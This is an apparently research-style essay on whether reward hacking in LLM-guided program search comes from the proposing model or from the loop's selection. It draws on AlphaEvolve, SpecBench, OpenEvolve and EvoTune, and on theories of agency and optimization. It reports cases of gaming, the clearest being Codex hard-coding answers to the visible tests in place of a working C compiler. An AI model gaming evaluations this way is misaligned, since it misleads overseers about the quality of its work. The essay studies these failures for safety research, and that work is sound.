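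Their description refers to the system as a whole, so it doesn't distinguish the model from the loop. In the positivity example, the model might have worked out what the evaluator doesn't check, or an optimization routine inside an evolved program might have exploited the gaps simply because doing so raised the score. The second explanation requires no understanding of the flaw. It is especially plausible here because many of the evolved programs were search routines that could try millions of constructions without calling the language model.

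One of their experiments separates the stated goal from the score unusually clearly. It used a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad about covering an n × n grid with as few rectangles as possible while leaving one square uncovered in every row and column. The prompt asked for a method that worked for every n, but the evaluator tested only values of n that are perfect squares, such as 16 and 25. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for every perfect square but inconsistent for other values.

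Selection explains this better than pursuit of the score at the expense of the stated goal. Targeting perfect squares does look like score-seeking, because the prompt specified all values of n. But the loop scored programs that worked only on squares the same as programs that worked everywhere, so selection didn't favor the general ones. The general problem may also be harder, since the best construction for perfect squares differs slightly from the best one for all n.

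Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an exploit in more detail in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*. When a language model reads a long text, it stores data about every token in a memory called the KV cache. The researchers used OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, to search for rules that delete most of this data without making the model's answers much worse. One edit removed the step that limits how much data a rule may keep. The resulting program deleted nothing, so it got an artificially high score.

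The edit changed code that the researchers had meant to lock, but OpenEvolve didn't enforce the restriction. Edits to this code caused problems twice in a 1,500-iteration run. The first edit removed most of the fields from a data structure early in the run, and the second rewrote the selection step at iteration 1,264. The lineage with the exploit then displaced one that had scored within about half a point of the researchers' best genuine rule.

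This record clearly shows that the loop kept an exploit, but there is little sign that the proposer aimed at it. The exploit came from leaving out a small piece of code, which a model could easily do by mistake, and it took more than a thousand iterations to appear. The model was a mid-sized version of Qwen3.5 with its reasoning turned off, so there was no written plan to examine. In their analysis of the failure, the researchers say the standard prompt never told the model that any code was off-limits, but elsewhere they describe the prompt as asking for changes to the editable region, so it's unclear how much the model knew. In response to the exploit, they made the evaluator reject any program that kept the wrong amount of data.

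*AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts an older case in which Samvelyan and colleagues (2024) searched for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers. A second model scored how unsafe each answer was, and the search kept the best prompts of many different kinds and mutated them further. Some of the resulting prompts were so unusual that they confused the scoring model too. It began to label safe answers as unsafe, and the search then favored those prompts. Replacing the scores with comparisons between answers made the problem less severe. *AI Finds A Way* attributes the problem to the search algorithm optimizing directly for the evaluator's score. That describes what the loop did, but mutation could produce strange prompts without any attempt to fool the evaluator.

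### A compiler that didn't compile

The case in *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) is much harder to explain as an accident. The study gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, such as writing a database or an operating system kernel. The agents could see and run one set of tests, which checked features separately. A hidden set checked whether the same features worked together. An outer loop decided which version of the code the agent continued from.

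On one task, OpenAI's Codex agent had to write a C compiler. It produced a 2,900-line program that recognized the visible test programs and returned stored answers for them. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The loop selected the program with stored answers because its visible score was higher.

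Codex wrote thousands of lines of stored answers to particular tests, which a bug wouldn't produce, so it must have been working toward passing those tests and not toward a working compiler. The loop then kept this program and discarded the better one. But Codex can read the tests, run them and revise its code many times in one session, whereas a basic proposer gets a prompt and writes one answer. Codex could have aimed at the tests even if the outer loop had never shown it a score.

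Deliberate exploits like this were rare. Much more often, an agent wrote features that worked separately but not together. Zhao and colleagues count both as reward hacking, which they measure as the gap between the visible and hidden pass rates. This gap is useful for detecting when visible tests overstate quality, but it's a poor measure of the agent's goal, since an agent that tries to write a working database and fails at the hard parts will also have a gap. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if many gaps came from limited ability.

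Another of their results supports this reading. They ran SpecBench on a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision, and it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nobody had developed this compiler against SpecBench, so the gap of 14.5 percentage points can't have come from aiming at the visible tests. Nearly all of it came from the compiler accepting invalid programs, which the tests used during its development had never checked for.

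A large gap didn't require selection by the outer loop. One search method had the agent repeatedly revise a single version of the code and returned the last version, whatever its score. With Claude Code, this method and two that favored high scorers all had gaps of 43 to 48 points. With Codex, a method that always kept the best version so far had the largest gap, which suggests that selection can make the problem worse.

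### How often do scores rise without real improvement?

An earlier study by the same group, included in the SpecBench paper, found larger numbers. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 tried to speed up 43 pieces of code for graphics processors and improve programs for ten optimization problems. The search ran for 100 steps on a limited public evaluation, and the researchers then applied a more realistic private one. In 73.8% of the graphics-code cases and 46.8% of the others, the public score improved but the private score didn't. The gap between public and private success rates on graphics code grew from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100.

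These figures probably overstate reward hacking. The public score for graphics code measured how fast one piece of code ran by itself, while the private score measured how fast an entire model trained. If a piece of code accounts for 1% of training time, making it twice as fast saves 0.5% of the total, which could easily be too small to distinguish from measurement noise. The study would then count a real improvement as a hack.

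A loop that keeps selecting on a flawed score has more chances to find a program that benefits from the flaw, so the growth over 100 steps isn't evidence that the proposer is responsible either. Repeated selection can widen the gap between public and private scores in programming contests in the same way.

One part of the study changed what the proposer was told but not how its work was scored. The researchers asked the model to review the search for signs of reward hacking, either at random intervals or after a score improved, and added any warning to later prompts. A warning might have stopped the proposer if it had been aiming at flaws in the evaluator. When reviews followed an improvement, the rate of reward hacking fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on graphics code but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on the optimization problems. Reviews at random intervals helped with graphics code at one frequency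 but not at a slightly higher or lower one. These results are too inconsistent to show how much the proposer contributes to reward hacking.

Changing the score affects both the proposer and the loop's selection, so it can't show which one caused a result. Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026), in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, searched for programs that solve logic puzzles with as many variables as possible. The starting program could solve most puzzles with 453 variables. When the score was the share of 320-variable puzzles solved, 62 new designs brought no progress on larger puzzles. With an expert-designed score, one run reached 2,560 variables and another only 640. The starting program already nearly maximized the 320-variable score, which left the loop little to select on and the proposer little to learn from, so either could explain the stall.

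### A test that separates aim from selection

To find out whether seeing scores makes a proposer exploit flaws, researchers would need to keep the flawed evaluator and change only what the proposer sees. In the bin-packing example, the test could work as follows:

1. The prompt says that the program must pack every item, and it includes the same parents each time. One of them crashes on a few items and scores slightly higher as a result.
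2. The researchers send the prompt thousands of times with the true scores, thousands of times without scores, and thousands of times with the scores shuffled among the parents.
3. They check every program the model writes for the exploit, including those that a loop would discard.

The slightly flawed parent matters because a score can't reveal a flaw that no program in the prompt triggers. But the experiments by Kwon and colleagues suggest that a high score can make a model more likely to copy a program, so the true scores might spread the bug through copying. The researchers should therefore separately count programs that skip more items than any parent did. A proposer that aims at the score should write more of these when it sees the true scores than in either of the other conditions. If selection is the whole explanation, the rate should be the same in all three conditions.

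Counting all proposals also makes the test much more sensitive. Suppose the exploit appears in 0.2% of proposals without scores and 1% with them. About 1,500 calls per condition would usually be enough to detect this fivefold difference. If the researchers instead ran full searches of 1,000 calls and checked only whether the winner contained the exploit, they might find it in about 86% of runs without scores and nearly all runs with them. The winners would then look much alike despite the large difference in the proposer's behavior.

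Methods for counting exploits already exist. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of programming problems that models can cheat on, checks for cheating with hidden tests, language model judges, detection of edited test files and human review. Vesper, the search system described in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, has a second agent inspect each program that passes evaluation and bars exploits from becoming parents of new programs. A log of everything the second agent flagged would be close to the count needed, though it would miss exploits in programs that failed evaluation.

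No published experiment in program search appears to compare how often a model exploits the evaluator when its past attempts are shown with and without scores. Kwon et al. and Agarwal et al. hid scores but measured performance or copying, not exploits. McKee-Reid et al. measured exploits but never showed a model its past attempts without the rewards. SpecBench's agents could always see the tests.

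The comparison would measure only the effect of seeing scores, and a model that learned to seek reward during reinforcement learning may exploit flaws even when it sees no scores. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark by Thaman in which this kind of training raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. A proposer trained this way could exploit the evaluator equally often with and without scores, so equal rates would show that seeing scores doesn't cause the exploits, but not that they are accidental. If the rates were equal, hiding the scores wouldn't prevent exploits, whether they were learned or accidental, and designers would have to fix the evaluator or screen the programs before the loop selects parents.

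## Is the agent the model, the loop or both?

Which part of the search counts as the agent depends on what one means by an agent. Fixing a flawed evaluator changes what the whole search works toward without changing the language model, which suggests that the goal was never in the model. But a model that reads its scores may start writing different programs after the fix, much as a person would on learning that the rules had changed.

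### A causal criterion

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different consequences. A firm that sets a price to maximize profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

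Their worked example is a mouse on ice that can go left or right. It slips to the wrong side 25% of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it tries to go left, with probability 0.30. If someone moves the cheese so that it is on the left 90% of the time, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that is trying to get the cheese should start going left.

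The mouse has to be aware of the change, perhaps by learning from repeated trials, so a wrong turn just after the cheese moves isn't evidence against its being an agent. The mouse also has to change direction because of where its choice leads. Kenton and colleagues test this by cutting the connection between the mouse's choice and where it ends up. Moving the cheese should then no longer affect the choice. If the mouse still followed the cheese, it would be doing so for some other reason.

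A thermostat is a borderline case of an agent. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat by itself isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction in reinforcement learning. The training process is an agent, but the trained policy generally isn't, because its weights no longer change.

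### Replacing the evaluator halfway

A frozen proposer looks like another thermostat. The earlier test, in which the bin-packing evaluator switches from scoring fullness to scoring speed halfway through the search, could be run with a prompt that doesn't mention the change and contains no scores.

1. The loop has already built the next prompt, from parents that pack well. The model is exactly as likely to write any given program as it was before the change.
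2. The loop scores its stored programs again with the new evaluator. The fast ones rise to the top, so later prompts contain faster parents.
3. The model edits those parents, and its new programs tend to be fast too.

The probability that the search produces program y under evaluator E is

P(y | E) = Σ_x P(x | E) · π(y | x)

where x is a prompt and π(y | x) is the probability that the model answers it with y. The evaluator affects only the first factor, which describes how often the loop builds each prompt.

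For example, suppose the model writes a speed improvement 10% of the time when its prompt contains tight-packing parents and 70% of the time when it contains fast ones. Under the old evaluator, 5% of prompts contain fast parents, so 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 13% of proposals improve speed. Under the new evaluator, 90% of prompts contain fast parents, and the share rises to 64% even though the model responds to each prompt as it did before.

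On one reading, the model hasn't adapted, because its policy is a fixed function from prompts to programs. Adding the scores to the prompt would change only the input to that function. The agent is then the search as a whole, and the model is a component of it.

The other answer is that a model that uses its scores adapts through its record. Any system with a memory, including the mouse, can be described as a fixed function of everything that has happened to it, so being a fixed function can't be enough to rule out agency. The search stores what it learns in text instead of in a brain. If slow programs start to score badly and the model responds by writing faster ones, it has learned from repeated trials, as the criterion requires.

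The second answer seems to me a better account of what "adapt" means, but it implies that the agent is the model plus its record, and in a basic search the record is part of the loop. It also applies only if the model uses the scores. In the example above, the shift from 13% to 64% came entirely from the loop's choice of parents.

To find out whether the model contributes, an experimenter could keep the parents the same and change only their scores to match the new evaluator. A shift toward faster programs would then come from the model. To test the reason for the shift, the experimenter could cut the connection between program and score, as with the mouse, by truthfully stating in the prompt that every new program will get the same score. A model that pursues a high score would no longer have any reason to prefer fast code, while one that just imitates the parents with the highest scores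 would keep writing it.

MacDermott and colleagues object that the criterion relies on distinguishing ordinary variables from "mechanisms", which determine how those variables behave, without defining what makes something a mechanism. They show that a system can count as an agent or not depending on whether the diagram includes mechanisms. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on which variables the researcher includes. This weakness matters in program search because the disagreement over the frozen model is largely about whether the record is part of the model's decision rule or its input.

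### Scores, selection, both or neither

The evaluator can influence proposals through the scores in the prompt and through the selection of parents. Turning each on or off gives four kinds of search. With selection off, the loop chooses parents without regard to their scores.

| | Selection off | Selection on |
|---|---|---|
| **Scores hidden** | The evaluator has no influence on proposals | The evaluator acts only through the choice of parents |
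| **Scores shown** | The evaluator acts only through the model's response to scores | The evaluator acts through both |

Replacing the evaluator does not change the proposals in the top-left cell, whatever the model is like. In the top-right cell, it can change them even if the model has no tendency to seek high scores. The bottom-left cell is the most informative about the model, because any change there must come from how the model uses the numbers. Most real searches with printed scores are in the bottom-right cell, where the influences of the model and the loop are mixed.

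Existing experiments come close to each cell. FunSearch belongs at the top right, except that its prompts show which parent is better. OPRO belongs at the bottom right. The version of OPRO without printed accuracies is closer to the top right, but it still sorted the instructions by accuracy. Song and colleagues' searches, which kept every attempt and its reward, belong at the bottom left.

Kwon and colleagues' copying test compares the two cells on the left. True rewards slightly changed what their 9-billion-parameter model copied, so the evaluator had some influence through the numbers alone.

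Yang and Shi come closest to filling the whole table with one set of tasks, but they don't include a search with inheritance and hidden feedback. We can roughly estimate its result on the support-ticket task, where accuracy was 0 with neither feedback nor inheritance. Their loop replaces a parent only when a new candidate scores strictly higher, so if no candidate ever scored above 0, the proposer would have kept editing the starting prompt even with inheritance on, and accuracy would have stayed at 0.

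Feedback without inheritance reached 0.500 on this task, and feedback with inheritance reached 0.925. If the two effects had simply added up, the total would have been 0.500. The other 0.425 came from the combination, so it makes no sense to credit it to either the model or the loop. But the feedback included the correct queues for failed tickets, so the result doesn't show that bare scores would combine with selection the same way.

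Even the searches without inheritance selected once, when they returned their best candidate at the end, but this selection couldn't affect any proposal.

### The whole search as the optimizer

If the progress comes from the model and the loop together, it may be a mistake to look for the one part that does the optimizing. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting points toward a small set of target states, even when something disturbs it along the way. Its first example is a program that calculates the square root of 2 by repeatedly improving an estimate. The program still arrives at the right answer if someone overwrites the estimate partway through.

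A program search can recover in the same way. If someone deleted the ten best bin-packing functions halfway through, the loop would select from what was left and the scores would probably climb again. The search needs the model to do this, but Flint argues that a part can be necessary without being the optimizer. A person trying to make money needs a liver, but it would be odd to conclude that the liver is trying to make money.

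He does allow that some systems divide more neatly than others into an optimizer and what it acts on. He also asks whether a tiny change could give a system a different target. By that test, the evaluator has a special role in program search. Changing the sign of the score takes one character of code and makes the search favor the worst programs. Replacing the language model, as Zhang and colleagues did 15 times with the same loop, changes how far the search gets but usually not its target.

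A review posted under Flint's essay makes the best objection, which is that agency requires learning as well as optimization. An agent can pursue its goal in many worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. Without that requirement, bacteria spreading through a population would be classed with AI systems, although the two call for very different precautions. A program search partly meets the requirement, because the same loop can work with an evaluator it has never used before. But a basic search starts each new problem with an empty database and the same weights, so it learns nothing lasting about how to search.

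Kenton and colleagues add that Flint's definition doesn't identify which part of an optimizing system is the agent and which is its environment. Flint would reply that there may be no answer. That reply isn't much help to someone deciding whether to change the model or the loop.

### Choosing what to try next

Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, instead divides optimization into selection and control. A selection process tries many options, gets feedback on each, and needs only its final choice to be good. A control process gets only one path. A heat-seeking missile, for example, can't fly many routes and keep the best, so it has to use its sensor readings to steer well the first time.

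The loop is a clear case of selection. A single call to the proposer is closer to control, because the model has to write a program without first seeing its score. Demski also describes a control problem inside the selection process: a good search algorithm needs some skill in choosing what to evaluate next, since every evaluation uses resources. The inner controller's target is to help the search find a good option quickly.

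This is the most useful description of what a proposer with scores might be doing. It also implies that how much the loop and the proposer each contribute depends on how long an evaluation takes. If testing a bin-packing function takes a millisecond, the loop can test millions of mediocre guesses, and the proposer hardly needs to direct them toward higher scores. If each test requires training a neural network for a week, the loop may get only twenty tries, so the result depends almost entirely on the quality of each proposal. Demski notes that when the search can't run any tests, only control remains.

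A controller can be very simple. A thermostat counts as one, and so would a proposer that makes small changes to whatever parent it sees. The proposer can therefore fill the controller's position in the search without using the scores to steer. Demski also doubts that selection and control are two kinds of thing. They may be two ways of analyzing the same thing, and he ends by saying he is still somewhat confused about the distinction.

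### Searching inside the model

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses a stricter standard, under which a system is an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that do well on an objective represented inside it. Behavior alone isn't enough to meet this standard. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because the person who designed it did the optimizing.

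The search as a whole meets this standard almost by definition, since it has a set of candidates, a procedure for trying them and an explicit score. Whether the proposer meets it depends on what happens inside the model during a call. The model might predict the scores of several edits and write the most promising one. It might also produce the same edit without comparing alternatives, in which case it isn't an optimizer, even if the edit is excellent. This is easier to investigate in reasoning models because they sometimes list alternatives before choosing, although the written list may not determine the choice.

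Hubinger and colleagues also use the term "mesa-optimizer" for an optimizer that another optimizer finds while searching for a way to solve a problem. Their main example is a neural network that becomes an optimizer through training. In a program search, the model that proposes programs can't be a mesa-optimizer of the loop, because the loop didn't produce it, though its own training could have made it one. The programs that the loop finds can be mesa-optimizers of the loop, and the search routines that AlphaEvolve evolved for mathematical problems fit the definition better than the model that wrote them.

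Demski's article is partly a reply to this definition. He objects that it leaves out powerful controllers, such as plants and guided missiles, which can pursue a target well without searching through options. Hubinger and colleagues concede in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent objectives that worry them. A proposer that reliably raised its score without searching, and changed direction whenever the evaluator changed, would be a concern for the same practical reasons as one that searched.

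### A goal that belongs to a character

The goal may instead belong to a character the model plays. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan et al., 2023) describes a dialogue system as playing a role that the conversation suggests. The paper compares the system to an improvising performer because it doesn't settle on one character in advance. It keeps a range of characters that fit the text so far, which narrows as the conversation continues.

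AlphaEvolve's example prompt tells the model to act as an expert software developer. Someone in that role would want to write good code and might want to beat the scores in the prompt. If the prompt presented the same programs as contest entries, the model might play a character who cares more about winning. If the goal belongs to the character the model plays, changing the framing should change how the model responds to the same parent programs and scores.

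The range of characters could also explain rare exploits. If 1% of a proposer's programs exploit a flaw, a hundred calls with the same prompt might produce 99 programs that a careful engineer would write and one from a character who games the test, rather than 100 from a single agent with a weak desire to cheat. A loop that selects on the flawed score would then keep the rare character's program and show it to later calls, which makes similar characters more likely to appear.

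But the role-play account doesn't easily explain tendencies that persist across roles. If reinforcement learning has given a model a habit of passing tests by any available means, it may do so whether it is playing an expert developer, a contestant or a student. It would then be natural to attribute the habit to the model. Attributing the goal to a character also doesn't change its effects, since a program written by a cheater gets the same score whether or not the cheater is role-played.

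The accounts give different answers for the four kinds of search:

| Account | Neither scores nor selection | Scores only | Selection only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | No agent pursues the score | The model with its record, if it uses the scores | The search, but not the model | The search, with an unknown contribution from the model |
| Flint | The score has no pull on the search | An optimizing system, if the model uses the scores | An optimizing system | An optimizing system, perhaps a more robust one |
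| Demski | Control without feedback on the score | Control with feedback | Selection, with guesses that don't use the score | Selection, perhaps with a controller that aims the guesses |
| Hubinger and colleagues | Depends on the model's internal algorithm | Depends on the model's internal algorithm | The search is an optimizer, and the model may be | The search is an optimizer, and the model may be |
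| Shanahan and colleagues | A character who follows the instructions | A character who may try to beat the scores | A character who follows the instructions | A character who may try to beat the scores |

The accounts by Kenton and colleagues and by Hubinger and colleagues agree most about a loop that selects proposals by score without showing the model the scores. In that case the search optimizes for the score, but the model need not. The accounts disagree most when the model sees its scores but nothing selects among its proposals. Under Kenton and colleagues' criterion, that model would be an agent if its proposals adapt to changes in the evaluator. For Hubinger and colleagues, the answer would also depend on how the model chose those proposals.

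### Giving the model more of the search

These answers apply to a proposer that writes one program per call and can do nothing else. *Lineage-Aware Search Control for LLM-Based Evolutionary Factor Mining* (2026) describes a system that strictly follows this design to search for formulas that predict investment returns. Ordinary code picks a family of related formulas, then picks parents within it. The language model only writes variations of those parents, which ordinary code then evaluates and stores.

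Giving the proposer a memory would be the smallest step away from this. *AGAR* (2026), a paper on combining program evolution with reinforcement learning, observes that such systems carry the search's state implicitly in their population of programs. Nothing in them estimates which families of programs are productive or which ideas are exhausted. If the proposer could write a note such as "caching never helps here" and the loop had to include it in every later prompt, the model would itself keep part of the record of the search. It could also leave instructions for a plan that takes several calls. A basic proposer can do that only by hiding the instructions in a program that the loop happens to keep.

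Letting the model choose parent programs would give it more control. If it could request any program in the database, it could return to a low-scoring design that looked promising, even though the loop's selection formula would have skipped it. *AGAR* describes EvoX, a 2026 system by Liu and colleagues, as evolving the search strategy itself. If a model writes the strategy, its output can influence which programs later calls see. But a loop that scores the strategies still has final control over which ones are used.

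The largest change comes from letting the model run the evaluator during a call. Coding agents can already do this, as Codex did with the visible tests in *SpecBench*. Such an agent can try three approaches, compare their test results and submit the best, so it does some of the selection itself. If researchers replaced the tests mid-session, the agent would see new failures and could change course before the outer loop did anything. By the causal criterion, the model and its session would then be an agent even though the weights stayed frozen.

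In some systems with coding agents, the outer loop does almost nothing. Yang and Shi describe CASD, a 2026 method by Singh and colleagues, in which a coding agent reads the records of all previous runs and writes a single prompt. Because the agent makes only one proposal, the method can't improve by selecting among parents, so any improvement due to the records must come from the agent's use of them.

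### Training on the scores

Training the proposer on its scores gives the evaluator a more lasting influence. *Algorithm Discovery with LLMs* (Surina, Mansouri and colleagues, 2025) does this with EvoTune, which runs a search similar to FunSearch, with two earlier programs and their scores in each prompt, and regularly pauses to update the model's weights.

For every prompt, the model writes several answers. EvoTune divides the working programs into a higher-scoring half and a lower-scoring half and pairs them at random. It also pairs programs that failed with ones that worked. Training then makes the better answer in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely, by reducing

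L = −log σ(β/r₋ − β/r₊)

Here r₊ is the probability of the better answer under the current model divided by its probability under the original model, and r₋ is the same ratio for the worse answer. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behavior. The formula uses only the ranking within each pair, so a win by one point counts as much as a win by twenty.

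Surina and colleagues compared EvoTune with a version whose model stayed frozen. They tested three small models on bin packing, finding short routes between cities, and fitting blocks into a grid, and ran each pairing of model and task ten times. EvoTune's best 50 programs scored higher on average in every pairing, and in most pairings its lead grew as the search continued. The average quality of all proposals rose in nearly every run, but improving the best programs took more careful tuning.

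Training can change the model's answer to the same prompt, which can't happen with a frozen model. A different evaluator would have led to different changes in the weights, so the causal criterion counts the model together with its training as an agent. That doesn't show that the model is an agent by itself, because between updates its weights are as fixed as any other proposer's. Hubinger and colleagues would say that the scores have optimized the model, which leaves open whether the model has learned to optimize for the scores.

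### What it takes to remove the goal

Where the goal is located determines what would remove it. In a basic search with a frozen proposer, replacing the evaluator should be enough to redirect the search if the loop also rescores its old programs. Otherwise, programs that the old evaluator scored highly will keep being selected as parents, and the search will continue toward the old goal.

Hiding the scores from the model removes whatever it was doing with them, but selection still pushes the search toward high scores. Designers worried about a model that aims at the score could reasonably hide the scores, but they should expect the search to find some of the same exploits anyway.

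Clearing the history returns a frozen model exactly to its starting behavior, because the first prompt gives the same range of answers as it did at the start. But the search still has its evaluator, so it will begin moving toward the same kind of program again. With a coding agent, clearing the history also means deleting its notes and any files it left for later sessions.

None of these steps would fully undo EvoTune's training. With the scores hidden and the database empty, the trained model would still favor the kinds of program that used to score well. Training it further with a new evaluator might not be enough either. EvoTune starts each update from the original weights, but it trains on high-scoring programs from the whole run, so the old evaluator's comparisons would stay in the training data unless someone removed them or rescored the programs. Restoring the original weights would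 also leave in place any habit of chasing test results that the model learned before EvoTune.

Analyzing the wrong part of a system can also hide a goal completely. Kenton and colleagues give an example from reinforcement learning, in which a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring and an actor takes the action the critic rates highest. A diagram that treats only the critic as an agent implies that the system isn't trying to influence its reward, because the critic's only goal is to predict accurately. A diagram that treats the pair as a single agent implies that the system is trying to influence its reward, which Kenton and colleagues consider correct. Similarly, a designer who tested a proposer one call at a time and found no sign that it pursued the score could wrongly conclude that the search doesn't pursue it either.
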